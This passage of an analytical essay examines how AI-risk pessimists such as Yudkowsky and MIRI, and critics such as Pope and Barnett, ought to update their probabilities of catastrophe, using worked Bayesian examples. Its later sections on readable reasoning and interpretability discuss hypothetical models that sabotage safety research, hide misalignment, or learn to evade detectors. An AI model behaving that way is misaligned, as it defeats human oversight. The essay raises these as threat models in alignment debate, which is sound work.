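| Opaque, hand-written reward | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Opaque, values from text | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The pessimist starts with a 0.935 probability of catastrophe. When deep learning wins, the pessimist rules out the legible machines, which is bad news and raises the probability to about 0.983. The pessimist then finds out that the leading networks learn their values from text, which is good news and lowers the probability to 0.95, slightly above where it started.

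The overall direction depends on the last number. If the pessimist had put the chance of catastrophe from text-trained networks at 0.90, the prior would have been 0.93 and the final estimate 0.90, so the whole sequence of events would have been mildly reassuring. Yudkowsky's answer to Patel implies that he prefers language models to an AI that emerged from a simulated struggle for survival. If he also thought in the 2010s that powerful networks would probably emerge from something like that struggle, the arrival of language models should have lowered his estimate, even if deep learning as a whole had raised it.

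### Whether anyone could have built the alternative

All this assumes that a legible machine could have reached human level. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, doubts that people could have had the sort of AI Yudkowsky seems to want. An AI needs facts about the world, such as that tires are usually black. If people write these facts into the source code, they also have to write that some tires aren't black, that muddy ones don't look black, and so on for everything else in the world, until the code is too long for anyone to understand. If they don't, the code must define a learning algorithm that acquires them. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and Yudkowsky considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

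A reply in *Where are the people building AGI in the non-dumb way* likewise divides AI into hand-typed knowledge and learning, and says only learning is likely to produce a powerful system. It adds that many learning methods do not use deep learning, but that these are probably not transparent either.

Learning can also make an initially legible machine less legible. *Glass box learners want to be black box* supposes that someone has written a short and beautiful algorithm for intelligence. As the algorithm learns and modifies itself, it accumulates knowledge until it looks like noise to an outside observer. The essay cites a proof by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that any program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. It also suggests that even the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence would probably have inner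 alignment problems. A commenter added that understanding an AI well often just means knowing how it will kill you.

Symbolic systems may also seem more legible than they are because people label their parts. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* describes a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet. A program based on this diagram works just as well if someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, but a reader would then have to work out what each part stood for, much as researchers do with the neurons of a network. A commenter replied that the title goes too far because the number of unlabeled parts matters. Five are easier to understand than five thousand, though nobody can read a system with either a trillion or a quadrillion. In machine learning research, *The Mythos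 of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that people can interpret simple linear models but not deep networks.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* goes furthest in denying that there was a better option. It argues that any good predictor of human text would be hard to read, because networks adapt to their subject. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces, while one trained on text has to represent everything people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn also thinks matrices are the easiest to study of the known ways to build a general intelligence. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of a connection between them is laborious, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it.

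The essay compares people who speak of inscrutable matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who calls the movements of the stars inscrutable and ignores Tycho Brahe's tables, which Kepler used to find his laws. Researchers have already found individual neurons that respond to Catholicism or Pokémon, and they have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But 1a3orn concedes that most of a large model remains unexplained, and that the lack of an easier alternative could be very bad news.

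One reply is that the successes of interpretability count against the essay. When researchers work out that a group of neurons detects curves, they can replace those neurons with an ordinary program written to do the same job. If they could do this for the whole network, they would end up with a readable program, something like old-fashioned symbolic AI. So anyone who thinks people can eventually interpret networks must also think that a readable program with the same abilities exists, and can coherently wish that people had written it directly.

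1a3orn answered that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, people can convert a common type of neural network into an enormous decision tree that behaves identically, but a method that searched for the tree directly might take billions of years. This is a good answer because a paradigm is a way of building AI, and people can't adopt one just because the program it would produce exists.

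Another commenter thought direct design would be slower than training but not astronomically slower. For decades people handwrote the rules chess programs used to judge positions, and the rules kept getting better until neural networks replaced them. Segerie and Gédéon report that Stockfish, a leading chess program, gained more than 700 points on the standard scale of playing strength before it adopted a neural network in 2020, while its code stayed about the same length. But chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules. A flower recognizer that Segerie and Gédéon built from simple parts, themselves small neural networks, was right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary network. They say the feasibility of their whole approach depends on whether a system can be general without being a mass of connections.

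The animal brains 1a3orn cites are weak evidence against legible intelligence, because evolution had no reason to make brains readable. As a commenter pointed out, they would be strong evidence only if believers in legible intelligence had expected evolution to produce readable brains. Unreadable brains are about equally likely on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Human engineers' failure to build readable intelligent systems is better evidence, because they were trying to.

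The most plausible alternative is probably a mixture. Several commenters suggested separating a network's knowledge from its goals, with one component that models the world and another that assigns value to outcomes. Each component might be hard to read, but people would at least know where to look for the goals. 1a3orn supported such efforts but doubted how far engineers could take them. If this counts as a legible paradigm, it had a better chance than symbolic AI, but it would have been a smaller improvement on current systems.

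The AI researcher Jacob Cannell was harsher in the same discussion. Defenders of Yudkowsky say he never thought neural networks couldn't work, only that other paradigms would be safer. Cannell replied that this doesn't help much "if no other paradigms ever had a chance".

He is right about the preference's value as a plan, but consistency depends on the probabilities people assigned at the time. Suppose a pessimist gave a legible route a 40 percent chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.70 on that route and 0.95 with deep learning. The pessimist's overall prior was then 0.85, and raising it to 0.95 when deep learning succeeded was coherent. If Cannell is right that the legible route never had more than a 1 percent chance, a better-informed person with the same views on safety would have started at almost 0.95. In that case the pessimist still updated consistently but had been too hopeful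 about the legible route, and deep learning's success corrected that mistake about technology.

### How much the alternative's chances matter

Conservation of expected evidence puts a limit on how much bad news deep learning could have been. Let *p* be the probability that a person gave to deep learning beforehand, and let *P* be their prior estimate of catastrophe. Let *D* be their estimate after deep learning wins and *A* their average estimate if something else wins, weighted by how likely each alternative was. Then:

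P = pD + (1 − p)A

The table works out *A* for several cases.

| Prior estimate (*P*) | Chance of deep learning (*p*) | Estimate after it wins (*D*) | Required average for the alternatives (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.901 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Impossible |

In the top row, a legible route would have lowered the estimate by 5 points, but the person gave it only a 2 percent chance. Deep learning therefore raises the estimate by a tenth of a point, and the odds of catastrophe go from 9 to 1 to about 9.1 to 1. Such a person can truthfully say that deep learning made things worse, but can't offer it as an important reason for their pessimism. In the next row, a legible route would also have lowered the estimate by 5 points, but the person thought it as likely as deep learning, so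 deep learning raises the estimate by 5 points.

People who went from 0.50 to 0.95 because of deep learning must have been much more hopeful about the alternatives. If they gave deep learning a 20 percent chance, their estimates for the alternatives must have averaged about 0.39. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, those estimates must have averaged 0.05. If they gave it more than about a 53 percent chance, no estimates for the alternatives could make the rise coherent, because deep learning alone would contribute more than 0.50 to the prior.

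The average of 0.39 also includes alternatives that the pessimists disliked. Suppose that half of the remaining 80 percent went to other opaque methods, such as evolving programs, with a 0.65 chance of catastrophe. The legible routes would then need a 0.125 chance of catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with Soares's remark about the strawberry, unless he expected a legible paradigm to arrive slowly enough for researchers to learn what goal to write. A pessimist whose estimate rose this far must either have been very confident in that research or have become more pessimistic for other reasons as well.

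It also matters when a person lost hope in the alternatives. In 2022 MIRI's *AGI Ruin* said that humanity could not survive on anything like the current path "or any other pathway we can easily jump to". If Yudkowsky had by then given up on reaching a legible paradigm in time, his *p* was already close to 1, and deep learning's later successes gave him little reason to raise his estimate on the ground that a better paradigm had lost.

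## Whether surprises about AI should make a pessimist more hopeful

Yudkowsky thinks people who are nearly certain that AI will cause a catastrophe usually shouldn't become more hopeful when they find out they were wrong about something. He explained why in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to *Full Transcript*, an edited text of the interview, a host asked him what a good outcome would look like. He replied that it would look like him being wrong, because his own understanding of AI predicted no good outcomes. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but a good outcome would require him to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier.

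### The rocket argument

Yudkowsky compared the situation to building a rocket for the first time. The builders are bound to be wrong about something. But it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel and made it easier to steer than they had feared.

The argument has two premises. The first is that success is a small target. In the same interview, Yudkowsky asked listeners to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny part of it. The sphere includes minds kinder than any human, but nobody knows how to select one. The second premise is that mistakes rarely hit such a target. A plan works if the planner understands the situation. If the planner doesn't, the result will be unplanned, and few unplanned results are good. Yudkowsky gave the example of a team that builds an operating system while doubting that computer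 security is very hard. He put their chance of producing a secure system at effectively zero.

He also appealed to the history of AI. The researchers who planned the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s thought ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in two months. By his count, it took about 70 years. He thinks newcomers to a field are usually too hopeful because they can't see why its problems are hard. He said people could learn to align AI in the same way if they had 50 years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

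### Whose mistake it is

Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the remark about rockets could refer to mistakes by the optimists or by Yudkowsky. Pope agrees that if the optimists are wrong about something, they should expect alignment to be harder than they thought. But he took the remark to be about Yudkowsky's mistakes, and in that case he thinks the argument is badly wrong.

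Pope compares Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who gives reasons why a rocket won't fly, rather than to an engineer who gives reasons why it will. Finding a mistake in the engineer's reasoning should lower everyone's confidence in the rocket, but finding one in the commentator's should raise it.

Suppose the commentator lists three flaws and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying the rocket. The chance of a successful flight is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If the engineers show that the first flaw doesn't exist, the chance rises tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Now suppose the mistake also shows that the commentator understands rockets poorly, and the chance that each remaining flaw is fatal drops to 50 percent. The chance of success is then 25 percent. So a single error can matter a little or a great deal, depending on how much doubt it casts on the other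 arguments. This is partly why people disagree about how much Yudkowsky's misjudgment of neural networks should count against him.

Pope could imagine only one position from which such a discovery should make someone more pessimistic. A person might put the chance of survival at one in a million before looking at any evidence, then raise it to one in 10,000 after finding reasons for hope. Losing one of those reasons would lower the estimate. Pope saw no sign that Yudkowsky thinks this way.

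In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky seems to hold something like the first half of that position. He told Patel that his confidence comes largely from ignorance. Nobody needs special knowledge to say that a lottery ticket will probably lose. Likewise, if nobody knows what a superintelligence will want, and very few of the things it could want leave room for humans, people should expect it to leave none. On this view, an objection that defeats one of his specific arguments, such as the comparison with evolution, removes support that his conclusion didn't need. His estimate could reasonably stay the same, though he would have no reason to raise it.

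So the disagreement is about which outcomes a person should treat as equally likely. Patel pointed out that people do know what they train AIs on and how they score them. Pope argues that the minds people could soon build occupy a tiny part of the sphere, because few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40. The experiment supports his claim that networks trained in similar ways turn out alike, but they could all have goals that are bad for people.

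Pope also thinks alignment is an easier target to hit than Yudkowsky suggests. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky's test of alignment was getting an AI to copy a strawberry cell for cell without destroying the world. Pope replied that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries either. Training data contains practically no examples of such people but a great many of people acting on ordinary human values, so those values should be much easier to teach.

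### Whether machine learning is like rocketry

Pope rejects the comparison with rockets even for the engineer, because machine learning tolerates changes that would wreck a rocket. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas a rocket wouldn't work if its fuel tank were swapped with a fin. Researchers can also join parts of separately trained networks without further training. Doubling a network's size and changing nothing else often makes it work better, but a rocket with twice the fuel might explode. Pope concludes that machine learning is as strange in its way as quantum mechanics, and that people shouldn't trust intuitions from elsewhere.

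Someone defending the comparison in a later discussion answered that it concerns alignment, not capability. A rocket whose thrust is doubled in one maneuver may still work perfectly, but it won't reach the moon. This is a fair reply to most of Pope's examples, which show that networks keep working after rough treatment but not that their goals would survive it.

Pope also argues that training an AI differs from computer security because training has no opponent. Attackers adapt, so a defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks today may soon stop almost none. If a technique gives an AI good values 99 times in 100, the training procedure won't adapt to defeat it. A misaligned AI would be an opponent, but only after the technique had failed. Yudkowsky objects that the first failure may leave no chance to try again.

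Machine learning has already produced one surprise of the kind Yudkowsky considers unlikely, in which the technology worked better than experts expected. According to Pope, classical theory led experts to expect that very large networks would memorize their examples and fail on new ones. Instead, the networks learned general patterns, and bigger ones often did better. A pessimist will say that this was good luck with capability, which training rewards directly, and that nothing comparable pushes an AI toward good goals. That may be right, but it is a claim about how training works, and the rocket comparison doesn't support it.

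Pope also found a case in which Yudkowsky overestimated a difficulty. Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic alignment researcher, about a complicated plan for training AI. Yudkowsky said that if such a plan could work on the first try, generative adversarial networks, a method for making images, would have worked on the first try too. He assumed they hadn't, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, in less than a day.

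By Yudkowsky's own comparison, that was good news. Suppose he had given the method a 10 percent chance of working at once, and was sure it would do so in any world where Christiano's plan works. Learning that it did work at once should then multiply his probability of such a world by ten. If that probability had been 0.1 percent, it would rise to only 1 percent. This small example shows that a mistake can be a reason to raise the probability of a good outcome and still leave that probability low.

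### What the rule allows a pessimist to expect

A pessimist can expect bad surprises, but their current estimate must already account for them. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.90, sees a 0.4 chance of a bad surprise in the coming year, and would raise the estimate to 0.93 if it happened. If it doesn't happen, they must lower the estimate to 0.88, because 0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.90. An uneventful year should therefore make them slightly more hopeful. If they would stay at 0.90 after such a year, they should have started at about 0.91.

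Yudkowsky described reasoning of this kind to Patel, though about the pace of AI rather than its danger. From 2015 to 2017, AI repeatedly progressed faster than he expected, and he began to worry that little time was left. In 2019 and 2020 progress slowed a little, and he concluded that there was more time than he had feared. He said a good reasoner's estimates go down as well as up. He also repeated his older advice that someone who keeps revising an estimate in the same direction should make the rest of the expected change at once.

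The same rule applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky already knows that he is wrong about something, so hearing it again shouldn't change his estimate, but learning which mistake he made can. In the example below, a pessimist starts at 0.99 and sees no chance of survival unless the mistake is a helpful one.

| Mistake discovered | Probability | Estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that doesn't help | 0.95 | 1.00 | +1 point |
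| One that makes alignment easier | 0.05 | 0.80 | −19 points |

This pessimist can expect 19 discoveries out of 20 to be slightly bad news. That is the defensible part of the rocket argument. Engineers who don't know how to make something work can't count on their ignorance to help them, and as one defender of the argument put it, an engineering problem isn't solved by turning out weirder than expected.

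A pessimist can't defensibly say that every discovered mistake should raise the estimate. The estimate is 0.99 rather than 1 only because some mistakes would lower it a lot. Yudkowsky told his Bankless hosts that he wouldn't keep fighting if he had no hope at all, and that his hope lies in being wrong, so he must treat some mistakes as very good news. This is compatible with what he actually said, which is that a helpful mistake would be surprising.

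When he made the rocket argument again to Patel, Patel suggested that someone at 99 percent would go to 99.5 if they learned that the problem was twice as hard, and to 98 if they learned that it was twice as easy. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that most updates over the previous 20 years had not been toward the problem being easier.

With Patel's numbers, a fall in the chance of doom is twice as large as a rise, so rises should be twice as common. The same holds at lower chances of survival, as long as each piece of news halves or doubles that chance. The probability of ten halvings in a row is then (2/3)^10, or a little under 2 percent. A pessimist who remembers 20 years of almost nothing but bad news was probably too hopeful at the beginning. Yudkowsky more or less admits this. He told Patel that 15 or 20 years earlier he had talked about having the first AI carry out what humanity would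 want on reflection, which he now calls a stupid idea even then.

### "0% instead of 0%"

Many critics find it hopeful that today's models learn from human text. When Patel compared such models with minds bred by ruthless selection, Yudkowsky granted that the models made a good outcome perhaps ten times more likely, but he described the improvement as "0% instead of 0%."

The answer does rank the two approaches, though it sounds like a refusal to update. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.01 percent with the bred minds and 0.1 percent with the text-trained models. The probabilities of catastrophe, 99.99 percent and 99.9 percent, look almost the same, but the odds are 9,999 to 1 in the first case and 999 to 1 in the second. The table shows how evidence of that strength, a likelihood ratio of 0.1, would change the estimates of people with other starting points.

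| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

The same news would barely move a near-certain pessimist but would take someone at 50 percent most of the way to optimism, even if they agreed on how strong the evidence was.

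How much Yudkowsky should have updated when text-trained models arrived depends on what he had expected. If he had thought the two kinds of AI equally likely, his prior estimate of the chance of survival was 0.055 percent, and their arrival nearly doubled it. If he had given the bred minds a 90 percent chance, his prior estimate was 0.019 percent, and it rose by a factor of about five. The full factor of ten applies only to someone who had been almost certain that the worse kind would arrive.

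Patel then asked more broadly whether people were more likely to survive in this world than in one where some other method had succeeded. Yudkowsky did not agree. He said that today's approach was the only one people had tried, not the least dangerous of several, and that better ones existed. He therefore ranks text-trained models as safer than minds bred by selection but less safe than some better approach that nobody has built. This ranking is coherent, and it allows the choice of paradigm to be either good or bad news.

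But he doesn't always describe good and bad news on the same scale. In the same interview he called the success of bigger networks grim news. If the chance of survival is so small that a tenfold improvement amounts to nothing, a tenfold worsening amounts to nothing too, though both are large when measured in odds. A pessimist who describes bad news in odds and good news in percentage points will seem to grow gloomier every year, even if the credences are consistent.

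### Telling a near-certain pessimist from one who never updates

Someone whose probability of doom falls from 99.99 to 99.9 percent and someone whose probability never changes will both tell an interviewer that everyone is going to die. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask how many times more or less likely they now think survival is. Yudkowsky is unlikely to give many such figures. He told Patel that he had long refused to put probabilities on dates because trying made him stupider.

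Predictions about the years before a catastrophe would be another way to tell. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong, and Patel was similarly unsatisfied with a theory that made one extraordinary prediction and hardly any others. Yudkowsky answers that endings can be easier to predict than the path to them. A weak player facing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison holds only up to a point, because people trust the chess program to win after seeing similar programs win many games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

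Events that both sides expect give an observer little evidence about who is right, so Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something they would predict differently. With some difficulty, they settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent and Christiano 8. Success would multiply the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view by two, and failure would multiply them by about 0.91. AI systems did reach the gold-medal standard in 2025. That supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI might improve, but it isn't direct evidence about whether improved AI would be deadly.

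People's actions can also reveal a change that their stated certainty hides. Yudkowsky had assumed that hardly anyone would support a halt to AI development. When friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it, he wrote an article for *Time* magazine calling for one, which a person who never updated wouldn't have done. He told Patel that the most favorable updates were of this kind, since AI systems had begun to alarm people in ways they could see, which might lead to better policy. However, this hope is about whether anyone will build superintelligence, so it lowers the overall estimate but doesn't change the conditional one.

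How much updating an observer sees also depends on when they start watching. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had made most of his negative updates by about 2018. If so, someone who started watching when ChatGPT came out should expect to see little change in his views, because the large changes had already happened. It would also mean that the success of language models after 2018 can explain only a small part of his pessimism.

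Patel found one surprise that should have lowered the conditional estimate at least slightly. Yudkowsky said he now thought it a bit more likely that AI would spend some time near human ability, and that his failure to picture this earlier was a bias. Patel asked whether the extra time raised the odds of survival, since people could study such systems and get their help with alignment. Yudkowsky replied that alignment was the worst task to give them, because people couldn't check the answers. That is a reason to expect little benefit from their help, but it doesn't explain why having more time to study them would be worth nothing. He didn't say that the surprise had made him more hopeful.

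## Which observations could lower a pessimist's estimate, and whether any did

People can make almost any surprise fit their views afterward, but they have a harder time explaining away an observation they described in advance as good news. Yudkowsky, Soares and other pessimists have named several such observations, and events have since tested a few of them.

### What pessimists said would give them hope

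In 2013 Yudkowsky named easy transparency as the most likely way for him to turn out too gloomy. He later wrote a much longer list as a prediction market on the site Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Traders bet on which of fifteen answers will be the reason if advanced AI goes well. An outcome counts as okay if existing humans escape death and other awful fates and the future contains at least a fifth of the value it could have had.

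In one of Yudkowsky's answers, somebody discovers a new paradigm that overtakes deep learning and is "much much more alignable than giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers." So he has put in writing an alternative that would lower his estimate, although deep learning was already dominant when he wrote it. Several other answers describe ways deep learning itself could go well. He didn't say what the early signs would be, but some follow from the wording.

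| Story in the market | An early sign that it is coming true |
|---|---|
| A new paradigm beats deep learning and is far easier to align | A rival system that is both strong and legible |
| Training on human data, then for kindness, just works | Models that stay kind in unfamiliar situations |
| AIs do the alignment research for people | AI-written proposals that survive independent tests |
| Progress is gradual enough for safe experiments at each step | No sudden jumps in ability |
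| Countries stop powerful AI for long enough | A treaty that holds |

Traders on this market bet on how likely each story is if the outcome is okay, not on how likely an okay outcome is. Yudkowsky warns that splitting an okay outcome into fifteen stories makes it sound more likely than it is. Still, evidence for one of the stories should raise a pessimist's estimate. Suppose a pessimist gives an okay outcome a 1 percent chance, and thinks a fifth of that chance comes from the story about training for kindness. If researchers then observe something three times as likely when that story is true as when it isn't, the chance of an okay outcome rises to about 1.4 percent.

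Soares has said that he believes humanity can solve technical problems this hard when people try, and that he was concerned the field wasn't trying. A large shift of effort toward the problems he considers central should therefore make him more hopeful.

A critic asked Soares what would convince him that researchers were making progress on getting AIs to care about people. The critic could think of nothing Soares would accept short of a nearly complete account of how a network works. Another participant, whose estimate of doom was below 99 percent, answered that a good theoretical argument would be enough. The participant gave the example of animals, which usually care for their offspring because genes that made them do so spread, but would be harder to persuade about AI, because an AI might change the pressures that shape it. This standard is reasonable, but good theoretical arguments are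 rare, so someone who holds to it will seldom have reason to become more hopeful.

### The 2024 dispute over predictions

Critics complain that pessimists rarely say what they expect to see before the catastrophe they predict. Barnett made this argument in 2024, when MIRI set out a communications strategy aimed at shutting down frontier AI development. He put the risk of extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to justify such confidence should be able to make new predictions that others can check. Barnett and colleagues repeated the complaint a year later.

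Some of MIRI's defenders repeated Yudkowsky's point that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said that chemists and physicists have strong evidence about where their systems end up, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. Another participant pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky. The astronomer need not know the asteroid's color, but the theory should predict something that can be observed before the impact.

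A forecaster who holds a milder version of MIRI's views gave a better reply, which was that a theory can be tested only against another theory. If MIRI and its critics expect the same things until it is too late, nothing that has happened so far can favor one theory over the other, and the critics have no more right than MIRI to claim it as support. The forecaster added that we should trust people who look for disagreements they can bet on. By that standard, MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI.

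A reader objected that testability isn't always symmetrical. If one person says Jesus will return and another says he won't, a return tomorrow would refute the second, but an ordinary day would refute neither. The forecaster answered that an ordinary day is slight evidence against a return, as long as the believer thought there was some chance of it happening that day. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, which means that evidence can count for or against either side's theory unless both give exactly the same probability to every observation.

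Another participant applied the theorem to MIRI, arguing that since MIRI seems to have grown more confident, it must have observed something its theory made more likely, and the opposite observation would have made it less confident. The theory would then have been testable all along, yet people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny that it makes predictions about the present. One of them answered that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. He had updated partly on seeing other people's hopes for alignment fail under scrutiny, and he did predict that there would continue to be no clear theory of alignment. If one appeared, he would have to become more hopeful.

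Pessimists can consistently say both that their theory makes the same predictions as their critics' theory and that deep learning was bad news. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in MIRI's view of AI and 0.1 in a moderate view, and that on both views deep learning had an even chance of winning out over a legible paradigm. On MIRI's view, the chance of catastrophe is 0.99 with deep learning and 0.90 with a legible paradigm. On the moderate view, it is 0.20 either way. When deep learning wins, the person's credence in MIRI's view stays at 0.9, because the result was equally likely on both views, but their overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.87 to 0.91.

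If MIRI's view and the moderate view predict the same chatbot behavior, that behavior favors neither view, so pessimists can't consistently say that misbehaving chatbots confirm MIRI's view over the moderate one.

Successful predictions about capability have the same limitation. One participant went back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found predictions that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The participant thought they had aged very well. If so, that counts against people who thought AI would never do such things, but not against Barnett, who also expected powerful AI and disagrees with MIRI about whether it will be deadly.

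### Models' grasp of human values

Yudkowsky's early essay on wishes describes someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be farther from the building's center, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, or anything else the person cared about. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication." His reason was that no training data could fully mark the boundary of a category like "good." In 2010 he praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

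By 2023, GPT-4 understood English very well without having taken control of the Earth's future. It also gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published that year, Barnett argued that this evidence should have made MIRI somewhat more hopeful.

Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is. He distinguishes this from the problem of building an AI that understands human values. A superintelligence might understand them perfectly and lie about them, which would make its knowledge useless to its designers. GPT-4 states its judgments openly, so people could ask a later model of the same kind whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function. Barnett thinks such a function would be about as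 reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

The pessimists reply that knowing values was never the hard part. Soares has said that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and comparatively little in choosing what to point it at. They can cite "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", an essay their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote about a decade earlier. Barnett reads the essay differently. He thinks Bensinger's genie cares all too much about the formula its designers wrote, but not about what they meant.

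MIRI's technical agenda supports both sides. It says that a system smart enough to work out its designers' intentions won't necessarily pursue them, but it also treats getting those intentions into the machine as a separate problem. Barnett seems right that MIRI expected both specifying values and making an AI care about them to be difficult, since Soares's own example of the sorcerer's broom is hard to explain otherwise.

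Survival requires solving both problems. Suppose people have a 0.3 chance of specifying good values, a 0.5 chance of keeping them stable as the AI improves itself, and a 0.1 chance of solving inner alignment. If success requires all three, the chance of survival is 1.5 percent. If language models raise the first number to 0.6, the chance of survival doubles to 3 percent, even though making an AI care is as hard as before. The reply that caring is the hard part therefore explains why a pessimist's estimate of doom stayed high, but not why it shouldn't have fallen at all. GPT-4 should have lowered that estimate at least slightly unless the pessimist had already put the first number close to 1.

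Bensinger, of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AI would be so good at language so early, before it could match humans at science in general, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI." Soares, also of MIRI, agreed that one possible argument for pessimism, that AI would be developed with hardly any exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models. Neither said that his estimate of the probability of catastrophe had fallen.

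Pessimists' defenders give two reasons why the estimate should fall only slightly. First, people's values change when they reflect, so even a very intelligent human doesn't fully know what "good" means, and an AI might learn this only after it had become too capable to correct. Second, a specification that works for today's models may still contain small errors that a much stronger optimizer would find and exploit. Both are good reasons for caution in generalizing from today's models. But a pessimist who used the genie analogy to explain why alignment is hard should count fairly obedient models as evidence that part of the problem is easier.

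One critic proposed a test for the years 2024 to 2029. If someone built a robot that cleaned rooms well, broke no vases, respected ordinary moral norms and let its owner switch it off, the critic thought people should say openly that a substantial part of the old problem had been solved, but doubted that all of them would.

A reader who later reviewed the whole argument thinks most people in the field changed their minds between 2007 and 2023, and complains that the first responses attacked claims Barnett hadn't made. The reviewer suspects that people forget what they used to believe, which would explain the poor record of these updates without any bad faith.

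### Readable reasoning

Yudkowsky called chain of thought a small ray of hope, which is the clearest case of a pessimist counting something about deep learning as good news. Models have since begun to write out long chains of reasoning routinely, and companies monitor them.

This news is better if a dangerous model would have to write its plans down. An alignment researcher at Anthropic argued that monitoring helps much less when a model can do a task without written reasoning. A model trying to sabotage safety research might only need to flip the sign of a few results, which takes little thought. Another researcher replied that a model that can't plan its sabotage in writing is far more limited, and that everyone should be pleased about this even if some sabotage remains possible. A third added that careful cross-checks would force such a model to reason more to avoid getting caught.

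The researcher who welcomed these limits also expected chains of thought to become unreadable or disappear in the long run. A pessimist who expected this should have included it in their estimate from the start. Suppose their estimate would be 0.86 if models' reasoning stayed readable and 0.92 if it didn't, and they think there is a two-thirds chance that it won't. Their estimate today should then be 0.90. If the reasoning does become unreadable, the estimate should rise by only 2 percentage points, and each year in which it stays readable should lower the estimate slightly.

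Pessimists have been consistent about readable reasoning. They said beforehand that it would help a little, and they still say so, though they increasingly doubt that the text reflects what the network is doing.

### Progress in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internals. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that easy transparency could prove him too pessimistic, so great success in this research, which he didn't expect, should have lowered his estimate more than almost anything else.

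In September 2022 he opened a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, people will be able to see inside a large language model any useful pattern whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. A reader recalling the market in 2026 said that Yudkowsky had bet its probability down to 25 percent.

If that was his own credence, he thought "no" three times as likely as "yes", so under the rule a "yes" would have to lower his estimate of catastrophe three times as much as a "no" would raise it. However, the question measures transparency imperfectly. As the reader noted, the answer could also be "no" because the patterns inside networks turn out to be simple and familiar, which would make the networks easier to read.

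Progress in understanding what happens inside networks has been real but modest compared with the growth of the models. A writer who reassessed Yudkowsky's arguments in the spring of 2026 thought researchers had "a little bit more idea" of what happens there, and expected faster progress because companies now train models to help with the work. A critic replied that, judging by the developers' own safety documents, confidence in the models' alignment was falling, because the methods for detecting hidden misalignment rely partly on the models being unable to conceal it.

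The Anthropic researcher also warned that developers might be able to detect that a model is misaligned without being able to fix it. If they train the model until the detector no longer flags it, they may only teach it to evade the detector. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *AGI Ruin*. Pessimists have thus been consistent about interpretability too. They said that easy transparency would be very good news, but transparency has proved difficult, and their estimates have barely moved.

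### The return of reinforcement learning

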